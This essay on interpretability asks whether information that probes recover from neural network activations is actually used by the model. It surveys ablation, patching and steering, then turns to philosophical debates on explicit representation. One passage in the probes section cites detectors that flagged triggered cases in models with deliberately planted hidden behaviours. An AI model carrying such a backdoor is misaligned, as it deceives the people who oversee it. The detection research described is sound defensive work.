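# Whether information recoverable from neural network activations is causally used by the model

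## Information present in a network and information the network uses

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers. Researchers can record these numbers and commonly study them by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact about the input from the numbers alone. Probes often succeed, and have recovered the parts of speech of words, the position on a game board, whether a statement is true, and whether a model is being tested.

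Such a result does not show whether the network uses the information the probe recovered. Philosophers of mind debated a closely related question before it arose in engineering. Classicists, who take thinking to be the rule-governed manipulation of symbols, held that information has no effects until something makes it explicit. Connectionists, who take thinking to be the passing of activation through networks of weighted units, denied this. Unlike those philosophers, people who study present-day language models can change a single internal number in a running network and see what happens to the output.

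### Activations, weights and the residual stream

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. For a given input, each unit takes on a number called its activation, and the activations of a layer together form a vector. A weight is a number, learned during training, that determines how strongly one unit affects another. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with the input.

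Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, which every layer updates by addition. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ computes

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

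The attention term (Attn) moves information between token positions, and the MLP term, a small network, transforms the vector at each position separately. The running total h, called the residual stream, is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. Information from an early layer can remain in this sum long after the last component that uses it, so a probe on a late layer may recover information that no later component uses.

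### Probes

The commonest kind of probe is linear. From a layer's activation vector h it computes

p = softmax(Wh + c)

Here the matrix W and the offset c produce a score for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The researcher fits W and c on labelled examples and keeps the network's weights fixed. If the probe then predicts the property better than chance on new examples, the property is decodable (or recoverable) from that layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in the network without influencing it.

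Their experiments show that a probe's error can fall from layer to layer even in a network that has learned nothing. In ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, the error of a probe trained to name the object in the picture fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, as if the network were gradually working out what the object was. But they also probed a small network for handwritten digits before any training, and its layers of random weights still reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The information about the digits was already in the image, and a random transformation happened to make them easier to separate.

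### Why decodability alone is weak evidence

Each layer is a fixed function of the layer before it, so no layer can add information about the input. Information theory puts this as the data processing inequality. Write I(X; Y) for the mutual information between X and Y, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If X affects Z only by way of Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Any information a probe finds in layer ten was already in the input, but how easily it can be extracted changes from layer to layer. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person quickly recognize the lion.

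Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the internal vectors of the language model BERT hold exactly as much information about a word's part of speech, for example, as the sentence itself does, provided that no two sentences produce the same vectors. On this view, researchers learn something about English from a probe's high accuracy, but rather little about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues took the result to show that the field needed a proper definition of "ease of extraction".

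The proviso about distinct vectors is realistic. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard text-generating transformers, under usual conditions of initialisation and training, different prompts yield different final-token vectors with probability one. The paper also presents a decoder that uses the vectors at every position of one layer to recover the prompt from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the vector there. It reconstructed all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average.

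A strong enough probe can recover from a language model's activations any property that someone could work out from the text. It could detect whether the prompt contains an odd number of the letter e, for example, but this would not show that the model keeps count. Restricting the probe to a linear formula prevents it from doing this kind of computation itself, which is the main reason researchers prefer simple probes (a later section on BERT covers further controls). Even so, the model may not use information that a linear probe can easily extract.

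Even a network with two hidden units can contain information that it does not use. Suppose the inputs a and b are each +1 or −1, independently of each other. The hidden units copy them, so h1 = a and h2 = b, and the output is 3·h1 + 0·h2.

| a | b | h1 | h2 | Output | Output with h2 set to 0 | Output with h1 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
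| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

A linear probe that puts all its weight on h2 recovers b without error. But the network's own weight leading out of h2 is zero, so deleting h2, doubling it or reversing its sign does not change any output.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) gives a general definition: a classifier uses a property M if forcing M to take one value rather than another changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. It also states as a proposition that a property can be decodable and fail this test, as the input b does. But the definition concerns the classifier as a whole, so it does not rule out the subtler mistake of assuming that a unit affects the output because it carries a property the classifier uses. Suppose the small network has a third unit, h3 = a, with an outgoing weight of zero. The output depends on a, and a probe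 recovers a from h3, but h3 has no effect on the output. This is close to the usual situation with a language model. Everyone agrees that the topic of a question affects the answer, and the probe finds the topic in layer twelve, but whether the model's answer depends on what the probe found there is an open question. In what follows, therefore, a network causally uses information only if the carrier of that information affects the output, on ordinary inputs, because it carries that information.

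### Four aspects of use

Neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists often mean different things when they say that an internal state "represents" something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) addresses this disagreement by distinguishing four aspects of representation. An internal state may carry information about something, which requires only a statistical dependence between the two. The information may be useful, meaning relevant to the system's goals. It may be in a usable format, meaning that downstream parts of the system could process it. And the system may actually use it, meaning that the state causally affects what happens downstream.

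How useful information is to a system and how easily it can be decoded are separate properties. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, which is useful for almost anything the person might want to do. But a linear readout of these signals cannot identify the object, and the visual system has to process them a good deal further first. By contrast, the brain of a rat searching a maze for food may represent the texture of the walls in a form that a linear decoder can read, although texture has no bearing on where the food is. (If the rat starts looking for a place to climb out, the same information becomes useful.) A state can even carry information that is both relevant and easy to decode without the system using it.

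A successful linear probe is evidence about the format in which a network's activations carry information. In the terms of Baker and colleagues, it supports an account of how a system could possibly produce its behaviour, but an account of how the system actually does so needs evidence of causal influence. Whether the format counts as usable also depends on the choice of decoder. An encrypted file is in a usable format for someone who holds the key, and the retina's output is in a usable format for the brain.

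A network can also use information that a linear probe cannot recover. All of vision depends on the retina's signals, even though a linear probe for objects fails on them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of mismatch in transformers that count objects in images. Probes recover the count from some activations that have no effect on the answer, and recover little from others that do affect it.

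Probes can still be useful for detecting a behaviour, which requires a reliable signal whether or not anything else in the model depends on it. Barez and colleagues cite work on models with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour, in which a simple linear detector separated triggered cases from normal ones almost perfectly. Problems arise when a researcher also takes the detected signal to explain the behaviour, or to show where to intervene to fix it.

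### The decoder's dictum

The same argument arose earlier in brain imaging, where the "probe" is a classifier that uses patterns of activity in a scan to distinguish experimental conditions. Researchers often treat the ability to decode information from a pattern of neural activity as strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) named this principle the "decoder's dictum" and argued that it is false.

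The argument for treating a linear classifier as a stand-in for the brain's own readout is that a downstream neuron, like the classifier, can form a weighted sum of the signals it receives, so the brain could extract whatever the classifier extracts. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain exploits it.

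Evidence comes from the visual system, whose organisation is comparatively well known. Most cells in the area V5/MT+ encode direction of motion, while fewer than half of the neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, are sensitive to motion. Yet one imaging study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. The higher accuracy in V1 appears to come from a quirk in how early visual areas respond that is absent from MT+. Decoders can also miss information that is present. In certain face-sensitive patches of the macaque brain, single-cell recordings show a strong code for face identity, but classifiers applied to scans of the same patches could not find it.

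Part of the difficulty with brain scans is that the scanner averages over large numbers of neurons. Artificial networks don't have this problem, because a researcher can read every activation exactly. The central objection still applies, however. A probe's success shows that some weighted sum of the activations yields the property, but the later layers of the network may compute quite different sums. Looking at the outgoing weight is enough to settle the question in the two-unit example, but a model with billions of weights has to be tested by intervention.

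### Ablation, patching and steering

Three kinds of intervention recur in the cases below.

In ablation, researchers remove a component or a direction from the activations, typically by setting it to zero or to its average value, and observe how the output changes. More refined methods try to erase one decodable property while preserving the other information.

Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another and lets the rest of the computation proceed as normal. If the output moves towards what the first input would have produced, the copied activations carried something that the later layers respond to.

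Steering changes the activations h to h + αd while the model runs, where d is a chosen direction and the number α sets the strength. The direction is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of inputs, such as requests the model accepts and requests it refuses.

### Three causal questions

People often describe the result of such an experiment by calling the information "causal". That word covers at least three questions, which can have different answers for the same information in the same model.

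One question is whether the information is necessary for the output. Ablation is the natural test, but it can miss information the network uses and can also suggest use where there is none. In a version of the small network with a backup, h1 and h3 both equal a, and the output is three times the sign of h1 + h3. Deleting h1 alone changes nothing, because h3 still gives the sum the same sign, although the output depends entirely on a and both units feed into it. Such redundancy is common in large models, and Barez and colleagues accordingly warn that unchanged performance after a removal does not establish that the model had no use for the information. In another version, the output is 3·h1·|h2|, where |h2| is the absolute value of h2. Since h2 is always +1 or −1, |h2| is always 1 and the value of b does not affect the output. Setting h2 to zero still reduces the output to zero, but not because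 b was lost. The definition above therefore requires that the carrier have its effect in virtue of carrying the information.

Patching and steering test whether changing the information is sufficient to change the output. If it is, researchers have a way to control the behaviour, which may be all an engineer wants, but they have not shown that the model normally produces the behaviour this way or that it has no other way to do so. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the inference from "patching these components changes the behaviour" to "these components are the mechanism". Patching other components may work equally well, and the behaviour may survive without the patched ones.

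Even if changing the information changes the output, the network may not use that information on ordinary inputs. Suppose the small network's output is 3·h1 + 5·max(0, h2 − 1), and h2 is at most 1 on every real input. The second term is then always zero on real inputs, so b has no effect on the output. Raising h2 to 3 would increase the output by 10. A researcher who steered along h2 would see a large, repeatable effect and might conclude that the network uses b, but the steering activated a pathway that no real input activates. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes an earlier counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which patching is misleading in a similar way. The patched direction had two components, one that tracked the concept but did not affect the output, and one that could affect the output but was normally dormant.

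Unusual activations are hard to avoid. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric reason. If a model's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a patched activation at distance r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They found that three popular intervention methods all moved activations off the natural distribution. This is often harmless, because the change lies in directions that later layers ignore, as changes to h2 do in the original two-unit network. Other changes are harmful, and checking whether the altered activations look normal may not distinguish them from the harmless ones. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in pretrained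 language models and then used a method that searches for a direction that produces the expected answer when transplanted. On one task, between 81% and 100% of the method's successes came mostly through the planted pathways. Measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying those successes.

A better safeguard is to install only values that the model produces by itself. Che and Li (2026) built the tests in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* on this rule. They took matched pairs of inputs, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not, and exchanged the value of a single internal feature between them. They measured the effect as a fraction of the natural difference in behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that a model declines to answer 80% of questions about obscure people and 10% of questions about famous ones. If installing the "obscure" value raises the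 10% to 17%, the feature has reproduced a tenth of the difference. Installing a value measures how far the feature is sufficient for the behaviour, while removing it, by the reverse exchange, bears on whether the feature is necessary. Removing a feature may do no harm if other parts of the model carry the same information, but restoring it can still bring the behaviour back. Che and Li therefore added a "rescue" test, which disturbs the model at an earlier point and then restores the feature.

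Che and Li mainly studied a published feature in the model Gemma 2 that responds to names unfamiliar to the model. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features. When they set the feature to values within its natural range, the model's readiness to answer barely changed. Steering hard along the feature does make the model decline to answer, but that alone does not show that the model normally uses it to determine whether it has enough information. A set of features for subject–verb agreement in a much smaller model passed the test with high scores for both sufficiency and use, so the test can give a positive result. Che and Li also tested another representation of the distinction between known and unknown names, the difference between the average activations for the two groups. In Llama 3.1, installing its natural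 value had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one, whereas in Gemma 2 installing it had a weak effect and removing it had a stronger one.

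## When information can act: a Turing machine and a connectionist network

In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers debated what kind of computer the mind might be, and part of the debate was about when stored information can have effects. *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (O'Brien and Opie, 1999) defends the theory that people are conscious of exactly the information their brains represent explicitly. Since people are not conscious of most of the information that guides them, the theory requires a great deal of information to have effects without being explicitly represented. O'Brien and Opie argued that a connectionist network can meet this requirement but a classical computer cannot.

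### Four styles of representation

Their vocabulary comes from Daniel Dennett, who in 1982 distinguished four ways in which a system can represent information. A Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, can illustrate all four. It has a tape divided into squares, with one symbol to a square, and a head that reads and writes one square at a time. A fixed table governs the head:

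δ(q, s) = (q′, s′, d)

When the head is in internal state q and reads the symbol s, it replaces s with s′, goes into state q′ and moves one square in direction d.

Suppose the tape holds three sentences in some code: "Ada is a parent of Ben", "Ben is a parent of Cleo" and "Any parent of a parent is a grandparent". On Dennett's definition, a system represents information *explicitly* if the relevant place in the system contains a physically structured object that has a meaning, and the system has a mechanism for reading that object. The three sentences qualify because the machine's head can read them. Marks that the head could not read would not qualify, even if an engineer looking at the tape could understand them.

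Together the sentences imply that Ada is a grandparent of Cleo. Dennett calls information *implicit* when something explicit logically implies it, whether or not the machine can draw the conclusion. O'Brien and Opie set this style aside as merely logical, because a consequence that a system has no way to derive cannot affect what the system does.

If the head's table includes instructions for combining sentences of this kind, the machine can write "Ada is a grandparent of Cleo" on its tape. Until it does, that information is *potentially explicit*. Dennett was thinking mainly of conclusions that follow from what is already explicit. O'Brien and Opie also include anything else the system can make explicit, such as a likely guess. Classicists rely heavily on potentially explicit information. They hold that people store a core of explicit sentences and derive the rest when they need it. Almost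 nobody has ever had the thought that 7,312 is greater than 4, yet everyone who can count knows it. It is hard to believe that brains store a separate sentence for every such fact.

*Tacit* information is the know-how built into the head. The tape has no instruction for matching the "Ben" in one sentence with the "Ben" in another, but the head is built to behave as if it were following one. An engineer could move many of the instructions onto the tape, as in a stored-program computer, but the head would then need instructions for following those instructions. Some have to be built in to avoid an infinite regress. Dennett credits this point to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle.

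### "Never causally active"

O'Brien and Opie's argument about the Turing machine runs roughly like this:

1. What the machine does next depends only on the symbol under the head, the head's internal state and the table.
2. While "Ada is a grandparent of Cleo" is only potentially explicit, no symbols on the tape express it.
3. The head does not contain it either. The table supplies a method for combining sentences, and the same method would serve for any family.
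4. So this information cannot affect the machine's next step, or any later one, until the machine has written the sentence out and the head has come back to read it.

O'Brien and Opie conclude that potentially explicit information in a classical system is "never causally active", and that it is as powerless as a logical consequence nobody has drawn. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of classicism, took a related view in *Psychosemantics* (1987): "No intentional causation without explicit representation." But as Steiner (2005) points out in *Mental Explicitness*, Fodor applied this only to "core cases", in which a thought that someone is having now causes another thought or an action. He did not apply it to standing beliefs that merely describe how a person is disposed to think, and he allowed that the rules of thinking might be built into the hardware. On his view, then, tacit information can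 still act, but the sentence about Ada and Cleo has no influence until the machine writes it, so he agrees with O'Brien and Opie on that example.

If they are right, a classicist who wants to reserve explicit representation for consciousness can explain unconscious processing only with tacit information. O'Brien and Opie think this is hopeless. Many beliefs that never come to mind interact to produce an ordinary decision, and classicists can explain how beliefs interact only by saying that explicit symbols operate on one another. Learning raises a similar difficulty. Classicists think we learn by forming and testing hypotheses, much of it unconsciously, and this would be impossible if every unconscious change were a change to the machine's basic operations. They therefore have to accept that a vast number of explicit symbols are processed unconsciously.

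A classicist can object that the argument makes potentially explicit information seem more inert than it is, because the symbols it would be derived from can still affect what the machine does. Suppose someone asks the machine who Ben's parent is. The head reads "Ada is a parent of Ben", which is also one of the premises for deriving the unwritten sentence about Cleo. But the content of that unwritten sentence plays no part in the answer. If an engineer erased the rule about grandparents, the machine could no longer derive the sentence about Cleo, but it would still answer "Ada". The claim of inertness therefore still holds for potential contents, although the symbols and machinery behind them may be as active as any others in the machine.

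A companion paper, *Cognitive Science and Phenomenal Consciousness* (O'Brien and Opie, 1997), makes a similar argument about availability. Some theories hold that a content is conscious when it is "poised" to guide reasoning and speech. O'Brien and Opie reply that whether a representation goes on to guide anything depends on later inputs and tasks. Given the right inputs and tasks, any representation could become influential, so at a given moment all of them are poised. The effects a representation actually has set it apart from the others. This is a strict view of availability, since one representation can surely be easier to reach than another. But it supports the distinction Baker and colleagues draw between usable information and information in use.

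### Weights that both store and process

O'Brien and Opie then apply Dennett's scheme to connectionist networks. They count a stable activation pattern as explicit because it is a definite physical state with a single meaning and has effects elsewhere in the system. The weights hold potentially explicit information, because a trained network can produce many different patterns given the right cues. Tacit information lies in the basic operations, which are scaling signals by the weights and summing them. The weights therefore both store information and form part of the basic operations, whereas a Turing machine keeps its stored sentences on the tape and its basic operations in the head.

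One of their examples is NETtalk, a 1987 network that converts written English into speech sounds. DECtalk, a conventional program that does the same task, needed hundreds of conditional rules and long lists of exceptions. NETtalk has no list of rules. Whatever it has learned about pronouncing the letter c is in the weights that turn the letters into activations of its 80 hidden units, and those activations into a sound.

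O'Brien and Opie argue that a connectionist network's stored information consists in its capacity to produce certain patterns. The network's weights and wiring fix that capacity, and they also determine how the network responds to any input. The stored information therefore governs the processing without first having to appear as a pattern of activation. O'Brien and Opie even say that all the information in a network is active every time the network responds to something.

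A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one output is enough to test this. Suppose it has been trained to output 5 for cue A and 1 for cue B, and has learned the weights 3 and 2, so its output is 3·x1 + 2·x2. The last column of the table shows the network after retraining, which changed its output for B but kept its output for A the same. Only the weights 6 and −1 give both of these outputs. The training did not include cue C.

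| Cue | x1 | x2 | Output with weights 3 and 2 | Output with weights 6 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | +1 | −1 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 0 | +1 | 2 | −1 |

Each weight helps store more than one answer, and the network uses both weights when it responds to A, so O'Brien and Opie are right to that extent. But the network gives the same answer to A whether its stored answer to B is 1 or 7. The stored answer to B is therefore inert by the same standard as the sentence about Cleo, although the weights that carry it are active.

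Cue C is a better case for the connectionist. If a is the stored answer to A and b the stored answer to B, the second weight must equal (a − b)/2, which is also the network's answer to C. The response to an unfamiliar cue therefore depends on both things the network has learned, and the network gives it without first producing either learned answer. Even so, "all the information" is too strong, because the first input is 0 for cue C and the first weight contributes nothing to the output. The next section discusses the harder question of whether anyone can single out one stored content as the cause of a response in a network that stores many more.

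A Turing machine will give the same answers as the network if its tape holds the two weights as numerals and its head has a program for multiplying and adding. According to the classical half of the argument, the machine's answer to B is inert until the machine has calculated it, while according to the connectionist half, the same answer is active in the network all along. Yet both systems depend on that answer in the same way, since changing it changes the response to C but not the response to A.

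O'Brien and Opie can avoid this problem because they deny that a digital simulation of a network contains patterns of activation. They say that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, and that an array of numbers lacks the causal connections that join the units of a real network. Their position is consistent but awkward to apply to present-day language models, which run as arrays of numbers on digital chips. Their argument still supports a more modest claim that, on both kinds of hardware, what a network has learned can shape its output without ever appearing as a separate item among its activations. A probe trained on activations may then have nothing to find. The 2024 essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises a related doubt about a proposed safety strategy of listing all of a model's features and checking whether each one is safe.

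### What counts as explicit

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with about thirty commentaries and a reply, and several commentators attacked the article's use of the word "explicit". The dispute matters because if the information in the weights is explicit after all, a network is no longer an example of inexplicit information having causal effects, so it doesn't refute Fodor's slogan.

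Hugh Clapin argued that weights meet Dennett's definition. The connections and their weights are a physically structured object in the relevant place, between the input and the output. They are one of many possible settings of the same network, each with its own interpretation, and the network "reads" them whenever activity passes through. The weights can represent information explicitly even though they store many things at once, just as the groove of a vinyl record explicitly represents music even though it carries all the instruments of an orchestra together.

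O'Brien and Opie admit in their reply that Dennett never required a separate physical resource for each item of information. They add this requirement because it marks a real difference between how symbols and weights encode information. That is a fair reason to draw a distinction, but it doesn't show that their distinction, rather than Dennett's, determines which information can act. Their own argument about networks implies that their distinction doesn't determine this.

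Clapin also thought that a pattern of activation could represent several things at once. If a network receives two inputs side by side, its hidden units will form one pattern that represents both. O'Brien and Opie answer that this only combines two patterns into a third. They say that a pattern's content depends on where it lies among all the patterns the network can produce, and that a pattern cannot lie in two places at once. This answer is weaker than it looks, because one position can fix several facts. A position on a map fixes both a latitude and a longitude, and a vector with hundreds of coordinates has room for a great many independent facts (a later section shows how one vector can hold the parts of a whole sentence).

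He proposed that activations seem more explicit than weights because the rest of the system can use them in more ways. If a system could read weights more easily than activations, the weights would be the explicit representations. Whether something is explicit would then depend on the processes around it, so nobody could tell by inspecting it alone.

If "explicit" means that a discrete object encodes the information, Jennifer Church could not see why a pattern of firing should count as such an object while the lasting structure of the neurons does not. If it means actual as opposed to potential activity, she argued, the information in that structure is also explicit whenever the neurons are active. O'Brien and Opie reply that she has confused "potentially explicit" with "potentially active". On their account, the information in the weights is active every time the network receives an input,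 but it is not explicit, because each weight helps to store many items.

Like Fodor, Max Velmans inferred that knowledge is explicit from the fact that it has influence. If a waiter brings the bill before the menu, a customer knows at once that something is wrong, without consciously going through the usual order of events. Velmans argued that knowledge that does this must be well enough formed to count as functionally explicit, even if it lies in connection weights. O'Brien and Opie answer that tacit information also does causal work in digital computers, where nobody calls it explicit. They add that the influence of unconscious knowledge is "causally holistic", meaning that the stored items always act together, never individually. Their first answer seems right, because the restaurant example shows that the customer's knowledge has an effect but not what form it takes.

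### Activity that is neither stored nor settled

The network's activations raise a different problem. O'Brien and Opie count a pattern as explicit only once it has settled, with the units firing together at a constant rate. Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez objected that one part of a network can start working on its inputs before those inputs have settled, so unsettled patterns have effects as well. (The criterion has little application to a standard transformer, where each layer computes its vector once and no settling takes place.)

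Marco Zorzi and Carlo Umiltà cited evidence from patients with unilateral neglect, who ignore everything on their left. The condition can follow damage to the right parietal lobe. In one experiment, Berti and Rizzolatti showed pictures of objects on the neglected side of patients with severe neglect. The patients were completely unaware of the pictures, but they responded faster to a related object on the other side, even when the two objects looked different and had only their category in common. Since the patients do not consciously experience the first picture, O'Brien and Opie's theory implies that their brains do not represent it explicitly. Zorzi and Umiltà argued that the theory's other styles of representation do not fit either. The effect depends on which picture has just appeared, and the usual explanation is that the picture leaves behind some activation that overlaps with the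 pattern for the second object. Long-term connection weights are unlikely to hold such a short-lived trace. If this is right, transient activity can carry a specific content and affect behaviour without counting as explicit on O'Brien and Opie's theory.

Dennett, writing with Chris Westbury, said that the article had left out part of his scheme. He had also described *transient* tacit representations, which a system can use only while it is in a particular state, and he and Westbury suspected that the settled patterns were of this kind. O'Brien and Opie replied that a network's basic know-how must lie in its weights, because the patterns depend on the weights. The two ideas are compatible, because the weights stay fixed while the current activations determine which of them have any effect. For example, a model that has just read a passage of French may be disposed to continue in French without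 containing anything like the sentence "continue in French".

Dennett and Westbury also asked what the theory implies about a stable pattern that plays no part in guiding behaviour. Dennett's test for any proposed conscious state was to ask, "And then what happens?" O'Brien and Opie defended their theory by appealing to the intuition that experiences cause what people go on to think and do. If so, they say, an experience must be distinct from its effects. This does not rule out idle patterns, which would still be conscious on their theory. That view is in tension with their description of explicit patterns, in which a system "reads" a pattern by being affected by it. Dennett's question should also be asked when a probe succeeds.

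### Steiner's alternative

Steiner separates the question of what is explicit from the question of what has effects, and he criticises two accounts of explicitness. The classical account, in his view, demands too much. Fodor required an explicit representation to have an internal syntax that enables it to take part in thinking, and Steiner sees little sign in the brain of the discrete, context-free symbols this suggests. He also rejects the slogan, because general background knowledge stored in connection weights can influence the transition from one thought to the next without being explicit. Fodor came close to admitting this in 1991, when he allowed that an explicit thought might permanently change a person's dispositions to think. Steiner keeps part of the slogan, since he doubts that a thought can cause anything unless at least one explicit representation is involved.

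The other account is the procedural one, which he finds in Clapin, Andy Clark and David Kirsh. Kirsh had listed four properties of written words: they have a location, they can keep their meaning when moved to a new context, their meaning is definite, and anyone who knows the language can access it directly. Clark and Clapin thought that distributed storage rules out the first three for mental representations, so they relied on the fourth and defined information as explicit to the extent that the system can access it easily and put it to many uses.

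Steiner objects that this account describes the system's abilities but too little of the representation. It would exclude the specialised representations of early vision, which affect what people do but are not available for general use. It would also count unused knowledge in the weights as explicit because the system could easily retrieve it. That blurs the difference between information a system can access at a given moment and information it is accessing.

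His own definition is that a content p is explicit in a system S at a time t when there is a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying p in S at t. The structure may span many units and share some of them with other structures. If units 1, 2 and 3 carry one content while units 3, 4 and 5 carry another, both can be explicit. But if exactly the same units carry both contents in the same way, neither content has a distinct structure, so neither is explicit. This definition usually excludes information in weights, though Steiner thinks such information can still have effects.

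This is probably the most useful of the three accounts for artificial networks, because it requires neither a language of thought nor easy access. But it relies on the word "function". Steiner lets an interpreter identify the structure by finding the set of active units that best fits the role the content would play. A probe also finds the units that best fit a property, so applying the definition still requires separate evidence that carrying the property is their function.

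### Three meanings of "potentially explicit"

"Potentially explicit" has a fairly clear meaning for a Turing machine, but for a trained network it can mean at least three things, and the philosophical arguments do not apply equally to all of them. Suppose a language model is processing the sentence "Tom had 17 marbles and won 25 more", and someone is about to ask it for the total.

O'Brien and Opie, when they discuss networks, use the phrase to mean content that the weights could produce, given a cue. For example, the model would answer "Lima" if someone asked for the capital of Peru, even if none of its present activations concern Peru. Their connectionist argument is about this kind of information. It shows that some of the weights behind the answer "Lima" may also help process the sentence about marbles, but not that the fact about Peru influences the total, just as the stored answer to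 cue B had no influence on the response to cue A.

Some content is not yet represented in the activations but could be computed from them by further processing. For example, the activations at an early layer may carry both 17 and 25 before any layer has added them. The classical argument applies to the total just as it does to the unwritten sentence about Ada and Cleo. Later layers can respond to the two numbers, but they cannot respond to a representation of the total until some layer has produced one. (The model may also reach the right answer without ever representing the total separately, for instance by working out the digits one at a time.) The connectionist argument is about the weights that will do the adding, and it does not show that the uncomputed total has any effects of its own.

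For this second meaning, the model's own layers must be able to do the processing. If a powerful probe did the addition itself, the probe, not the model, would have made the total explicit.

Suppose a linear probe on a late layer recovers the number of letters in Tom's name, but the later weights do not respond to the direction the probe uses. On Dennett's definition, this information is not explicit, because the model has no mechanism for reading it there. It is not potentially explicit either if the model has no way to make it explicit. It looks explicit only because the researcher's probe supplies the missing mechanism.

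O'Brien and Opie's argument does not cover this last case, in which a clear trace of the information is present but the weights that would have to pass it on do not respond to it. The classical half of the argument is about information that the system has not yet written down, and the connectionist half is about information stored in weights that drive the processing. So a researcher cannot defend a claim about a probe by pointing out that information in a network acts without becoming explicit, because that is true of information stored in the weights, and the probe has found something in the activations.

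## One fact among sixteen stored in the same weights

The two-weight network in the previous section was small enough that arithmetic could show which stored answers a response depended on. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a network with 73 adjustable numbers and argued that, for networks of this kind, it makes no clear sense to ask which stored fact produced an answer. They added that if human memory works the same way, people do not have beliefs.

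### Networks A and B

Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The hidden and output units each add a learned constant, called a bias, to the signals they receive. The network receives a sentence such as "Dogs have fur" as 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. An output near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false". The table gives the codes and the judgements the network learned, with a dash for combinations outside the training set.

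| Property | Code | Dogs (11000011) | Cats (11001100) | Fish (11110000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| legs | 00111100 | true | – | false |
| scales | 00110000 | false | – | true |
| fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |

Ramsey and colleagues trained the network with backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts every weight and bias slightly to reduce the error. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified two sentences that were not in its training data, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

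They then trained a twin, Network B, on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the fact about eggs. (Some of the difference may have had nothing to do with eggs. Two training runs that start from different random weights usually end with different weights even when the data are identical.)

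### Propositional modularity

The argument depends on three common-sense assumptions about beliefs, which Ramsey and colleagues together called *propositional modularity*. First, beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Second, beliefs are semantically interpretable, meaning that each has a content that general laws about the mind can mention. Third, individual beliefs cause other beliefs and actions.

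Their example of individual causation involves Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief alone would have been enough to reach that conclusion. On the common-sense view, there is still a fact about which belief he used on this occasion, or whether he used both.

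This problem did not arise in older computer models of memory. In a "semantic network", each proposition has its own node, joined by labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete one node without changing the others, and a search through the network may finish without reaching the node for "Cats have paws".

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, adds the sensible qualification that people gain and lose beliefs in small clusters. Someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone, for example, also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. This matters for anyone trying to remove just one belief from a model.

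### The argument from shared weights

The reasoning about Network A goes roughly as follows:

1. Whenever the network answers, many weights, biases and hidden units contribute.
2. Each of them helps to encode many propositions, and the information about any one proposition lies scattered among them.
3. So no distinct part of the network represents a particular proposition, and it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of that proposition played a causal role in an answer.
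4. Common sense assumes that such questions about beliefs generally do have answers.
5. So if networks like this give the best account of human memory, nothing in the mind fits the common-sense notion of a belief, and beliefs should go the way of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

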